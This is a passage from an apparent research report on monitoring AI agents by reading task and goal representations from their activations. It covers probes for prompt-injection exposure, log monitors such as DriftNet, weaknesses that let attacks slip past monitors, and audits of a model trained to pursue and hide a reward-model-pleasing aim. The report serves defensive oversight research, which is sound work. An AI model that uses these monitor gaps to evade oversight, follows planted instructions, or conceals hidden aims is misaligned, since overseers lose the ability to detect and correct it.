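Whatever stays the same under both instructions cancels, including the appearance of the objects and any preference learned in training.

A network can represent an instruction without following it. Suppose the network picks up whichever object has the higher number, that training has given A a 0 and B a 5, and that an instruction adds 1 to the object it names. When told to pick up A, the network has 1 for A and 5 for B, so Δ_A is −4. When told to pick up B, it has 0 and 6, so Δ_B is −6. The formula correctly gives *I* = 1, yet the network picks up B both times. When the instruction is to pick up A, adding more than 4 × *I* to A's number would make the network follow it.

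In the real network, Ji and colleagues added 32 × *I* to the requested object. On tasks that changed which object to pick up, success rose from 3.8% to 53.0%, and the gripper reached the right object 80.0% of the time, up from 7.0%. Moving the component associated with the familiar object to the requested one worked about as well. The instruction was apparently already in a form that the rest of the network could use, but too weak to determine which object the gripper went to. As with other large amplifications, the result is less informative about how the network behaves at normal strengths.

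Ji and colleagues also trained the network so that a linear readout could pick out the requested object, without showing it any new movements. Across a wider set of tasks, success rose from 5.1% to 65.1%. The training roughly quadrupled the length of the instruction's component in one layer while leaving its direction nearly unchanged.

If control works like this in language models too, it is a matter of degree, and an overseer who reads the instruction would also have to read whatever competes with it. But these robots choose among a few visible objects, so the competition may be much simpler than it is inside an agent that writes commands.

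### Signals that a model will comply

An overseer would prefer a signal that distinguishes an instruction the model will follow from one it has only read. *How LLMs Follow Instructions* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, 2026) describes two findings from 2025 that suggest such a signal exists. Heo and colleagues found a direction in the activations that predicted compliance, and Stolfo and colleagues suggested that the activations at the first token of the answer were enough to predict it.

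Rocchetti and Ferrara's own results seem to contradict this. They trained probes on nine tasks, such as writing a sentence of exactly four words or a positive review, in three models with up to eight billion parameters. After the prompt ended and before the response began, the probes predicted whether the response would satisfy the instruction with near-chance accuracy. During the response, their accuracy was 85–95%. Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that models monitor compliance as they write and do not plan it in advance.

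There is a simpler explanation. The examples paired each prompt with correct and incorrect responses, taken from a mixture of model-generated text and existing datasets. If the model under study did not write a response, its activations before the response cannot depend on what comes next, because the model attends only to earlier text. A probe on those activations would predict correctness only at chance, even if the model had fully planned to comply. Once the response begins, the probe can use cues in the text, such as the positive words in a positive review. The high accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model was checking its own compliance.

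The probes transferred poorly between tasks, and one probe trained on all nine tasks did worse than separate probes for each. These results are some evidence against a single signal for compliance, although they also concern whether a text satisfies an instruction.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses a more suitable label, whether the model itself succeeds. It trains linear probes to predict this from activations after the instruction and before the answer. Success rates seem to become harder to decode when the model reasons at length. Success also differs from compliance, since such a probe may detect only how hard a task is. For example, an agent without permission to delete files will fail to delete the draft no matter how strongly the instruction controls its attempts.

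Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, looked for the layer at which a model moves from reading an instruction to carrying it out. They copied activations between pairs of prompts that differed minimally. In the Llama models they tested, this often changed the answer up to a certain layer and mostly stopped doing so after it. The boundary was at a similar layer for two-step tasks. The same method could be used to compare instructions that a model follows with ones that it refuses or only quotes. If the boundary appeared only for instructions the model follows, it could be a sign that a represented task is controlling the model's behavior.

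### Attitude and content

In a 2025 paper, the philosopher David Chalmers offered a way to describe what is missing from these readings. The paper is about propositional interpretability, the project of explaining an AI system in terms of its attitudes to propositions. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that the agent deletes the draft. An attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing, wanting or fearing it. A goal then combines a particular attitude with a proposition, which is its content.

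Reading "delete, draft" from an agent's internal representations reveals most of the content but not the agent's attitude toward it. The agent might aim to delete the draft, aim to stop someone else from deleting it, believe it has already been deleted, or be quoting an email that mentions the deletion. It would have to represent deletion and the draft in all of these cases.

Attitudes also have to be bound to contents, just as operations have to be bound to files. Otherwise, an agent that wants the report archived and fears that the draft will be deleted would look the same as one that wants the draft deleted and fears that the report will be archived.

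Researchers can identify an attitude by its effect on behavior. An agent chooses commands that lead to an outcome it wants and avoids commands that lead to an outcome it fears. Researchers could instruct a model to bring about some outcomes and prevent others, train a probe to distinguish the two, and test the probe on outcomes left out of its training. This would be a held-out combination test with attitude as one of the parts. They could then intervene to replace wanting with fearing and check whether an agent that was about to delete the draft now protects it. The experiments on language models described so far mostly changed the task and kept the attitude fixed.

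### A goal as an argument to a planner

If a goal is a separate part, a system might use the same planning process for every goal, much as it can use one delete command on any file. Planning would be the operation and the goal its argument:

actions = plan(goal, situation)

In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth based a proposal called "retarget the search" on this idea. He supposed that a capable system would contain a general search process and that its own concepts would include something close to what people want. People could then find where the search holds its target and replace it with a better one, without understanding everything else in the system.

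In 2023, Alexander Turner, Ulisse Mini and others tested a small version of this on a network trained to move a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. They found 11 channels, or groups of units, that tracked the location of the cheese. Editing these channels gave them only partial control over where the mouse went, because the network held the information in several places. The mouse also tended to head for the top right of the maze, where the cheese had always been during training, so the network had more than one target.

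It is also uncertain whether the edit changed a goal. If the network was seeking cheese, moving the cheese in its internal map changed only its belief about where the cheese was. If it was seeking a particular square, the same edit changed its goal. The mouse would go to the same place either way. The robot experiment is somewhat closer to retargeting, because adding *I* changed which object counted as requested without changing the objects' represented locations.

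### A language model in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a goal and a plan inside a language model agent, citing Chalmers's framework as the basis for their analysis. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a relatively small open-weight model from OpenAI. It received a text map with a marked goal square and chose one move at a time.

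Their behavioural tests directly checked whether one task served another. In some grids, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key, which it always did. When they removed the door, the key became useless and the agent picked it up in only 17% of runs. Fetching the key was therefore mostly a means to reaching the goal. But 75% of the agent's wasted moves in these grids were towards the key, and when two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the agent collected the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that an association from training, such as the link between keys and progress in games, competes with the goal in the prompt.

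To see what the agent represented, they trained probes on activations from the end of the prompt to predict whether a given square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. A nonlinear probe was right about 70–75% of the time, but on the grids where it did best, a linear probe was right only 39% of the time. The nonlinear probe nearly always marked the true goal square, but it also marked neighbouring squares as the goal. Its best single guess was on average less than two steps from the true goal, even on the largest grids. It identified walls much less clearly.

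After the agent had written out its reasoning, the map was harder to read, with accuracy falling from 75% to 60%. A second decoder, which tried to predict the agent's next ten moves, showed the opposite change for the immediate future:

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the squares | 75% | 60% |
| Next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |

For sequences of five moves or more, activations from before the reasoning predicted the moves better than those from after it. Accuracy was only 7.3% for five moves, but guessing would give 0.1%. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift during reasoning from a broad picture of the grid and the route towards choosing the next action. An overseer would thus do better to use the earlier activations to find out where the agent is heading and the later ones to find out its next move.

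Arghal and colleagues also tested the agent's moves against its own decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the moves were optimal on that map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true map. They attribute many of the errors to an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But more of the moves, about 87%, were optimal on the true map, and a wrong move can be optimal on a slightly shifted map by chance. When they allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, more moves were optimal on the decoded maps than on the true one, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for a move to count as optimal.

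The probe located the goal square on the map. Because the prompt always told the agent to reach that square, the experiment couldn't show whether the agent represented it as a destination or only represented its location. An agent told to avoid the square would presumably also need to represent its location. Interventions did not resolve this ambiguity. Changing activations in a single layer, at the positions where the probes worked, did not affect the agent's moves. Changes had an effect only when Arghal and colleagues made them in all layers at once, and only at the tokens of the map or just before the action.

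*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with some of the same authors, studied 3,194 decisions by the same model in one grid with a key and a door. The researchers estimated how much the agent valued each state from its choices, then calculated how much less expected value each move had than the best move under the agent's decoded beliefs. This gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards, even though the agent's exact position had become harder to decode. The comparison is shaky because they fitted separate value models before and after reasoning. The earlier model predicted only 29.2% of unseen moves, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four, while the later one predicted 45.2%.

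Their interventions are more convincing. They gave the model the prompt from one decision and part of its reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. When forced to choose immediately, the model gave a probability of 60–67% to the move the reasoning had originally led to, and only 13–17% to the move it had originally chosen for the prompt. Adding one sentence that recommended the model's second choice also usually changed its decision.

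Editing activations did much less. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, the same as adding a random direction. Replacing the whole state at the last 12 tokens of reasoning succeeded in 20.8% of cases. The key-value cache still held the rest of the reasoning, so the model could still read its original decision from there. The agent's preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. The state that controls an agent's action may therefore be spread over hundreds of tokens, and an overseer who reads only the last few could find a trace of the decision that has little effect on the action when changed.

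Okcu and colleagues also found three cases that resemble goal neglect. In each, the model chose to walk into a wall, yet when asked about the grid, it correctly reported that the wall blocked that direction.

### Whether there is a goal to find

These experiments all assume that a system has a goal that researchers could in principle locate. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. Their strongest argument against looking inside a system is multiple realisability, the idea that very different mechanisms can implement the same goal. For example, the mechanisms that lead two systems to seek cheese may have nothing in common.

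Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks. They then trained linear and nonlinear classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Both kinds of classifier performed at chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly.

If the networks had a hidden layer, the failure has a more ordinary explanation. Suppose a network with one input and one hidden unit multiplies the input by *w*₁ and then by *w*₂, and outputs yes if the result is positive. With weights (2, 3) or (−2, −3), it outputs yes for positive inputs. With (2, −3) or (−2, 3), it outputs yes for negative inputs. These four weight pairs form an exclusive-or pattern, so no linear probe can separate the two tasks from the weights. The weights still determine the task, because the product *w*₁*w*₂ is 6 for one task and −6 for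 the other.

A nonlinear probe could learn to use the product, but this gets much harder as networks grow. The order of hidden units is arbitrary, and ten of them can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways without changing what the network computes. A probe trained on a thousand examples would be unlikely to learn that these arrangements are equivalent.

Reading activations within one trained network avoids this problem, because the weights are fixed and each unit has the same connections on every prompt. Ji and colleagues found one component that marked the requested object and used it to redirect the robot. Rajcic and Søgaard's experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether such readings are possible. It suggests that a probe built for one model won't work on another, even if both have the same goal. Their networks also only sorted points into two classes, which is a minimal form of having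 a goal.

Multiple realisability remains a difficulty inside a single model, since instructions and examples can set up the same task through largely different attention heads.

Rajcic and Søgaard make two further arguments that do not depend on their experiment. The first is that a goal may lie partly outside the system. A mouse can be searching for cheese while representing only something yellow. Likewise, if somebody swaps the contents of two files, an agent looking for "the draft" may delete the wrong document even though its internal state is the same as before. The second is that a system may not need to represent its goal at all. They cite research in which neurons in mice tracked the animal's progress through a task. An agent could similarly work through a familiar sequence of steps without representing where the sequence leads, although finding a representation of progress does not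 rule out a representation of the goal.

They also point out that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger, and its behaviour in one maze fits all three. An overseer doesn't have to settle every such question, because two descriptions that predict the same actions in every situation are equally good for oversight. The choice between descriptions matters when they predict different actions in a situation nobody has tried. An agent that deletes a draft because the user asked and one that deletes it to free disk space behave the same way when the disk is short of space. When the disk has enough space, only the first can be trusted to carry out the instruction.

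## Monitoring the current task by reading its components

An overseer who doesn't know what controls an agent's commands could still check whether the task the agent represents just before acting is one the user asked for. A component-based monitor would do this by reading the parts of the task separately. For the agent told to "archive the report and delete the draft", it would work as follows:

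1. Before the agent starts, the overseer turns the instruction into a record of the authorised task: archive goes with the report, delete goes with the draft, and certain constraints apply, such as "send nothing outside the company".
2. Whenever the agent is about to issue a command, probes read the operation, the argument and the constraints from its activations.
3. A further readout recovers the binding of arguments to operations.
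4. An ordinary program compares the result with the record.
5. If the two differ, the program pauses the agent or asks a person to decide.

If the third step returned "delete the report", the program could stop the agent before it deleted the file. None of the systems described below performs every step, but researchers have built something close to each one separately, mostly for other purposes.

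| Step | Closest thing built | Still only a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Record the authorised task | A saved activation from before the agent reads outside text | A record of permitted operations and arguments |
| Read the parts | Probes for whether an agent needs a tool and how risky the call is | Probes for the particular operation, file and constraints |
| Bind them | Probes that pair people with countries, jobs and foods | Binding operations to arguments |
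| Compare | A classifier that detects a new task without identifying it | Comparing part by part |
| Respond | Extra reasoning that a program inserts after a warning | Blocking a command because its parts don't match |

### The arithmetic of parts and alarms

Monitoring a task by its components takes fewer readouts than monitoring each whole task separately. As with the vectors of the additive code, 70 readouts would cover the 1,000 tasks made from 20 operations and 50 arguments. The same 70, plus one for binding, would cover the roughly 500,000 ways of giving an agent two of those tasks at once. This works only if each component is represented the same way in every combination, and some are not. In Gemma, for example, the representation of the instruction to use a loop varied with the programming language.

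The drawback is that errors accumulate. Suppose the monitor reads an operation, an argument, a constraint and their binding, each correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, it reads the whole task correctly 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of the time. This figure would be 95% if the errors always coincided and 80% if they never did, so independence is close to the worst case. To read the whole task correctly 99% of the time with independent errors, the monitor would have to read each part correctly about 99.75% of the time.

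A monitor that read each part with 95% accuracy and raised an alarm at every mismatch would therefore interrupt an obedient agent on about 19% of its steps. Even with a much better monitor, most alarms can be false when departures from the task are rare. Suppose an agent departs from its task once in 10,000 steps, and the monitor detects 90% of departures and raises a false alarm on 1% of other steps. In a million steps, the monitor would catch 90 of the 100 departures and flag 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary steps, so only about one alarm in 110 would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000 ordinary steps.

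The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how often the agent departs from its task. If an agent working through web pages full of planted instructions departed from its task once in 100 steps, nearly half of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

### Detecting that the task has changed

The simplest way to avoid reading the parts is to check only whether the task has changed. In *Get my drift?* (2024), Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues compared a model's activations before and after it read outside text, such as a search result or an email. They took the activation at the last token both times and subtracted one from the other:

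Δ = *Z*(user's task + outside text) − *Z*(user's task)

They then trained a linear classifier on Δ to detect whether the outside text contained an instruction. To strengthen the signal, they wrapped each prompt in a request to list the tasks the model was about to carry out, and they read the activation before the model answered.

They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen text with a planted instruction higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In all six models, the classifier exceeded 0.99 at its best layer, even though they trained it only on harmless planted instructions and tested it on malicious ones. On a harder private collection with long documents and several languages, it scored 0.934 in the only model they report.

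Models showed similar changes in their activations whether they carried out the planted instruction or ignored it. The changes were smaller when the user's prompt told the model to disregard instructions in the text. When Mixtral 8x7B summarised old chat logs, which are full of requests to another assistant, a strong warning of this kind reduced the average change from 1.15 to 0.54, about the same as for clean text. The signal therefore depends on how the prompt tells the model to treat the text, but it doesn't indicate whether the model will follow the planted instruction. Abdelnabi and colleagues say it is unclear what the activations capture. The classifier also doesn't identify the new task, so an overseer would learn that a web page contained an order but not that the order was to delete the report.

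The approach has since worked in agents and in much larger models. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on eight models, ranging in size from 2 billion weights to 2.8 trillion (Kimi-K3). The probes read a single activation just before the agent responds to the result of a tool call, and predict whether that result contains a planted instruction. On tasks, attacks and system prompts that were all absent from training, the probe at each model's best layer scored between 0.934 and 0.979. These scores are slightly inflated because the researchers chose each layer by its performance on the same test.

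A probe with an AUROC this high can still raise many false alarms. If the scores for clean and planted text followed bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.977 would catch about 69% of planted instructions at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and about 18% at a rate of one in 10,000.

Dong and colleagues labelled each step by whether the agent had seen an attack, regardless of what it did next. They then used a language model to rewrite attacks until Qwen3-8B obeyed the planted instructions. The probe still detected these attacks from the model's activations, with an AUROC of 0.999. They call this difference between what can be detected in the activations and what the agent does a knowledge–action gap.

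A monitor can apparently prevent many departures from a task even without identifying which task the agent would have switched to. Whenever the probe's score was high, the researchers inserted the start of a passage of reasoning about injected instructions, which the model then continued. On difficult tasks, the share of successful attacks fell from 34.6% to 0% in Qwen3.5-27B and from 47.2% to 2.9% in Qwen3-8B.

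A probe can also get a near-perfect score by detecting something much more superficial. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a probe on a 7-billion-weight model that reads screenshots of web pages. The probe separated pages with a malicious banner from ordinary pages with an AUROC of 0.998. They then replaced the words in the banner with gibberish of the same length, in the same font and position. The probe's AUROC for the malicious banner against the gibberish was 0.489, no better than guessing, so it had presumably learned to detect banners. The comparison used only 20 pairs of pages, so the probe may have picked up a little of the meaning too.

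Li and colleagues found that four simple measurements, including the increase in prompt length, identified every attack that used instructions hidden in text, while the probes scored 0.705 and 0.771. Testing on new attacks, as Dong's group did, makes such shortcuts less likely but can't rule out a cue that all attacks share, perhaps a command addressed to the reader. The better control is text containing a command that the agent has no reason to treat as an attack.

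Probes for an aim that shapes a whole conversation may also do much worse than probes for a planted sentence. *What happens when a collusion probe only finds a thin signal* describes a small pilot of a linear probe for identifying which agents had instructions to collude. The probe scored 0.60 to 0.66 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and 0.55 to 0.60 on scenarios left out of its training.

### Restoring a trusted request

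Another way to monitor a task is to compare it with a case that a person has already checked. Variengien and Winsor copied a request from one prompt into another in their experiments, and they used the same operation as a safeguard. Their prompts asked a question about a story but contained distracting text that made the model produce an unrelated word. They took one prompt without a distraction, had a person verify the answer, and saved the middle-layer activation that holds the request, at the prompt's last token. They then copied this activation into the runs with distractions.

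Accuracy rose from 15.5% to 97.5% in Pythia-12b and from 0% to 70.5% in the much smaller Pythia-410m. Prompts without distractions were unaffected. The method could also be used to flag suspect answers, since an answer that changes after the copy suggests that something other than the user's question determined the original. This doesn't require anyone to know the right answer to any of the new questions, so it would be useful if a model were answering questions that its overseers couldn't.

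The safeguard works only if the overseer has a verified example of exactly the right request. Because the copied state holds the request as one unit, 1,000 tasks would need 1,000 verified examples. If researchers could copy the operation and the argument separately, 70 might be enough, but the model would have to represent the two separably at the place where they copy the state. The experiments also used one-token answers, whereas an agent doing a long job may form a usable task representation only just before each part.

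### Reading parts and binding them

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) come closest to the second and third steps of the component-based monitor, but they read facts instead of tasks. They gave a 13-billion-parameter model short texts about two people, each with a country, a job and a favourite food, and tried to recover every fact, such as that Carol lives in Italy, from the activations alone.

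Four probes, one each for names, countries, jobs and foods, examine the activation at every token. A probe reports the item it finds, or nothing if no score passes a threshold. To pair the other items with names, the method uses the matching labels that Feng and Steinhardt had found on bound items. To measure whether two labels matched, the researchers first erased the difference between the labels, which reduced the model's answers about who lived where to guesses. They then calculated which small, joint changes to the activations for a name and a country would restore the right answer. Fifty of the 5,120 dimensions were enough to capture these changes. For each country, job or food it finds, the method picks the name whose activation matches best along those dimensions.

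The researchers trained the probes on simple templates and tested them on the same facts rewritten as short stories and then translated into Spanish. The table shows how often each probe found the right set of values and how often the method recovered all six facts without adding a false one.

| Text | Names | Foods | Countries | Jobs | All six facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 99% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 97% |
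| Stories | 99% | 85% | 92% | 88% | 55% |
| Spanish | 92% | 58% | 88% | 74% | 26% |

On the stories, the accuracies of the four probes multiply to 68%. If their errors were independent, every part was right in about 68% of the texts, and binding must have failed in about a fifth of those. Most individual facts were still correct, so the method would be more useful to an overseer who needed one fact than to one who needed the whole description. The binding measure also did poorly at distinguishing the second and third of three people.

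Feng and colleagues used texts in which a country can only be where someone lives, so the kind of attribute reveals the relation. A monitor for agents would also have to read the operation and bind it to the right files, because archiving and deleting both apply to files.

They also tested the probes on a model that was giving false answers. When a text began with "Always answer the opposite", the model's answers were completely right for only 7% of the templates, down from 100%, while the probes still recovered all the facts in 98%. This makes the probes useful for finding out what the model has understood but limited for monitoring its task, because the readings were almost the same with and without the injected instruction. An overseer who saw only these facts could not have told that the model was now doing something else.

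To work on tasks, the method would also have to bind each order to its source, since an email can contain the same order as the user's instruction. The monitor would still have to identify which task controls the agent's actions.

### Probes before an agent uses a tool

Two recent projects read agents' internal representations immediately before they act, but look for broader properties than the operation and its argument. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained one probe to predict whether the next step needs a tool and another to predict whether the tool call is low, medium or high risk. For example, looking something up is low risk and sending a message is high risk. They trained the probes on features of GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3 27B, the same kind of features used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Probes trained on the raw activations were more accurate on the main test, but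 the researchers preferred features because they let a person inspect what triggered a warning.

The first probe was right on 75.3% of steps in GPT-OSS and 71.4% in Gemma. In GPT-OSS, it detected 74% of the steps that needed a tool and raised a false alarm on 23% of the others. The agent often failed to call a tool it needed, and the probe flagged about 75% of these omissions. Its detection rate was thus about the same whether or not the agent made the call. This suggests that the probe tracks whether a step needs a tool, as the researchers trained it to do, rather than whether the agent intends to call one.

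Such a probe could be a reasonable check for forgotten steps. The agent missed about a third of the calls it needed, so over half of the probe's warnings would be correct if its errors are unrelated to the agent's. If there were only one departure in 10,000 steps, the same error rates would mean that only about one warning in 3,100 was correct.

The risk probe was 90.3% accurate in GPT-OSS, but 88.8% of the calls were low risk, so always predicting "low" would have been nearly as accurate. Its results on high-risk calls are more informative. It identified 49 of 69 and wrongly marked 20 of the other 918 calls as high risk. The probe transferred poorly to another benchmark. The probe for needing a tool agreed with the correct answer on 87.7% of steps in GPT-OSS and 77.7% in Gemma. However, the agents' reported error rates imply that about 88% of the steps needed a tool, so always predicting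 that a tool was needed would have been at least as accurate.

Tatsat and Shater also propose a program that would allow, review or block each call by comparing what the task requires, what the probes read and what the agent is about to do. This is close to the last two steps of the component-based monitor, but they didn't build the blocking stage or test whether the features control the agent's choices. Removing features changed the probe's output, which shows only that the probe relied on them.

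The second project concerns memory in agents on long jobs, which have to condense their history to save space and sometimes need to retrieve what they removed. In *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) collected 72,912 decision points, had a language model label those where the agent needed to condense or retrieve, and trained linear probes on the preceding activations.

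| Readout | Need to condense | Need to retrieve |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the text and number of turns | 0.751 | 0.552 |
| Last token, final layer | 0.831 | 0.765 |
| Average over all tokens, final layer | 0.712 | 0.696 |

Controls like the comparison with length make a probe's score informative. Length alone provided most of the signal for condensing but not for retrieving. The need to retrieve was also slightly easier to read halfway through the layers than at the end, although the difference was smaller than the variation between test runs.

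Dong's results also depended on where the signal was read. The best layer was the second of 32 in one Qwen model and the 38th of 78 in GLM-5.2, and in the two models where the researchers tried other positions, the signal weakened once the agent had written its tool call. Instructions and examples can also set up the same task through largely different attention heads. A component-based monitor would therefore need calibration for each model and each way of presenting a task. It would sometimes find nothing even though the agent had a task, so it needs a third verdict, "unreadable", besides match and mismatch. Permitting unreadable steps would give an attacker a way past the monitor, but flagging them as mismatches would add false alarms.

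### Deciding what the user authorised

Even with perfect readings, the overseer would need something to compare them with. If the user says "tidy up the folder", the instruction names no operation on any particular file. The overseer could permit every operation on everything in the folder, but then deleting the report would raise no alarm. Permitting only what the user mentioned would raise an alarm at almost every step, including the first one, when the agent lists the files. A language model could draw up a more sensible record of what is permitted, but it would have to predict what the user would accept, which is the same judgement the overseer doesn't trust the agent to make.

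A user can also authorize instructions in outside text, for example by telling the agent to do whatever Anna asks in her latest email. Abdelnabi's group count any instruction in outside text as a departure, harmless or not, so their classifier would treat Anna's request as an attack. A component-based monitor could in principle do better by adding her request to the record, if it could tell her email from a forgery.

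Harmless parts can also form a harmful whole. An agent may have good reasons to copy files, read the client list and use an outside server, even if nobody wants it to copy the client list to that server. A linear alarm on an additive representation can't always distinguish such a combination from harmless ones, as the exclusive-or example showed. Reading the parts first avoids this limit because the program in the fourth step can then apply any rule to them. The rule could even be a table with a separate verdict for each of 1,000 tasks, though someone would have to decide those verdicts.

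Harm that is spread over several steps is harder to detect. Suppose the agent pastes the client list into a newsletter and later sends the newsletter to its subscribers. Both operations match the record, and the monitor would read the second only as "send the newsletter". It would also have to know what the newsletter now contains, which a single activation may not show. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used prompts in which objects move between boxes, followed by a question about one box. At the last token, the model represented the contents of the box in question but not those of all the boxes. The monitor may therefore have to keep its own record of what has happened to each file.

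### Monitors that read the log

A monitor that reads an agent's whole log can follow changes of this kind without seeing any activations. In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained a small transformer with under two million weights to do this. For each step, it receives the tool, its arguments, the result and the agent's stated reasoning. It also receives a simple record of what is authorised, in the form of four features that show whether the agent is writing to an address or website outside the user's known contacts and domains.

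DriftNet labels the whole run as hijacked or not, and each step as ordinary, the entry point of an attack, hijacked, or an attack that the agent resisted. On 1,722 test runs, it gave these results:

| Type of run | Runs | Flagged as hijacked |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 775 | 763 (98.5%) |
| Ordinary | 525 | 8 (1.5%) |
| Attack that the agent resisted | 218 | 0 |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking | 204 | 6 (2.9%) |

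It also found the exact entry point in 98.7% of the successful attacks. The third row is the most relevant to probes, because it shows a log monitor distinguishing agents that obeyed an attack from agents that only read one. Dong's probes don't make this distinction, and the changes Abdelnabi's group measured were similar in both cases.

The test was probably easier than real use. One language model generated all the runs, which had between 3 and 11 steps. The names and companies in a run also provided strong clues, since looking up its fictional setting was enough to classify 86.9% of runs correctly. No attacker tried to evade the monitor. With DriftNet's error rates, only about one alarm in 150 would be real if one run in 10,000 were hijacked.

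The attacks it missed are a better guide to where activations might help. In 11 of the 12, the hijacked actions were ordinary operations within the user's own systems, such as freezing a card or moving an email to another folder. When a hijacked action looks like routine work, a log monitor has to rely on the agent's stated reasoning, which may not mention the real purpose. However, in 9 of the 12, the supposed entry point contained no readable instruction, so some of these may be errors in the data.

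An overseer can read activations before the agent commits to a command, which is an advantage over reading logs. DriftNet's published results come from completed logs, in which the labels for early steps can depend on later steps. Pinjari and Saint-Germain suggest running DriftNet on a growing log, but it would then typically identify an attack only after the first hijacked action, which may be too late if that action deletes a file.

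It is less clear how much information activations provide beyond the text. Just before an agent chooses its next token, its activations are determined by its weights and the text it has read, so a monitor with the full text lacks only information about how that model processes it. Some successful probes may not use even that information. When Dong and colleagues had Qwen3-8B reread the transcripts of other agents, a probe on Qwen's activations detected planted instructions about as well as probes on the agents' own activations. This is useful for overseeing closed models, but it means the probe was detecting something about the text that Qwen could read about as well as the agents could.

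A more demanding test would use two versions of a model, one trained to obey planted instructions and one trained to ignore them. Both would read the same text, and a probe would have to predict which one would obey before either acted. A probe that detects only exposure to an attack should fail, because both models have seen the same attack. A probe that passed would provide information that no log monitor could get from the text alone.

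In the meantime, an overseer could use both kinds of monitor and act only when both raise an alarm. Suppose each detects 90% of departures and raises false alarms on 1% of other steps, and their errors are independent. In a million steps that include 100 departures, the first monitor would raise 90 real alarms and 9,999 false ones. The second would also flag 81 of the real ones and about 100 of the false ones, so almost half of the remaining alarms would be real. The benefit would be much smaller if both monitors were responding to the same suspicious sentence in a web page, because they would tend to raise the same false alarms.

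## Auditing for an objective that nobody instructed

An auditor who suspects that training has given a model an aim nobody instructed has no user request to compare it with. The auditor also can't fit a probe for the aim, because labelling examples would require knowing what it is. The aim may also be active only rarely. If it affects one prompt in 1,000, an auditor who runs 500 prompts has a 39% chance of including at least one that it affects, and needs about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance.

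### What familiar parts would offer

Compositional representations would help with the lack of examples of an uninstructed objective. Suppose an agent has picked up a tendency to copy client lists to an outside server. Copying, client lists and outside servers all occur in legitimate instructions, so researchers could fit probes on those instructions and use them to detect the unfamiliar aim the first time it appeared. Researchers would also have to read how the parts are bound together and the agent's attitude toward the result, since an agent that guards against leaks represents the same parts.

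The audit would produce a list of leads, and the auditor would have to follow up each one by testing the model's behaviour. Checking 20 operations with 50 arguments means checking 1,000 combinations, so a false-alarm rate of 1% for each would produce about ten false leads.

This approach fails if one of the parts has no human name. A model might sort files by a property that helped it earn reward in training but that no word or short phrase describes. If it deleted only files with that property, the probes would detect deletion but not its argument.

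The aim might also exist only as a disposition. Suppose training has made an agent add 0.2 to the score of any command that keeps an extra copy of a file. The agent would make too many copies, even if none of its activations represented copying as a goal. Probes would respond when it was about to copy a file, just as they would in an agent that had been told to copy it. An auditor could find the tendency only by comparing many of the agent's choices or by comparing the model with an earlier version.

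Finally, the model might encode the aim as a single conjunctive pattern that resembles none of the patterns for its parts. Probes for the parts could then miss the aim or detect the nearest familiar task instead, much as the averaged state for the invented function "kanex" made Gemma write an ordinary digit sum.

### The auditing game

Researchers test auditing tools on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a hidden aim or habit. In the best-known case, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model the hidden aim of pleasing reward models, which score outputs during training. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), the model learned 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, such as that they favour recipes containing chocolate even when chocolate is completely inappropriate, and was then trained to hide these biases.

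Teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Some of their tools needed only text. One made the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal things it has learned to conceal as an assistant. Another had it continue raw text with no chat format. Teams also used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into features, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that these helped identify the objective.

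The result is weaker evidence than it seems that an aim can be read from activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the interpretability tools that succeeded in this game did so by helping auditors trace the model's odd behaviour to the training data that caused it. In a real audit, such data might be extremely rare, or no particular data might be responsible.

*Diff Mining* studied the same setup with a method that compares a model's token scores before and after the extra training and lists the tokens that changed most. The list included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language involved in another bias) and "AI", which hints at what the biases have in common. In this report's terms, the method mostly recovers arguments. Someone who saw only "chocolate" could not tell whether the model adds or avoids it, let alone that it does so to get a higher score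 from a reward model.

### Fourteen hidden behaviours

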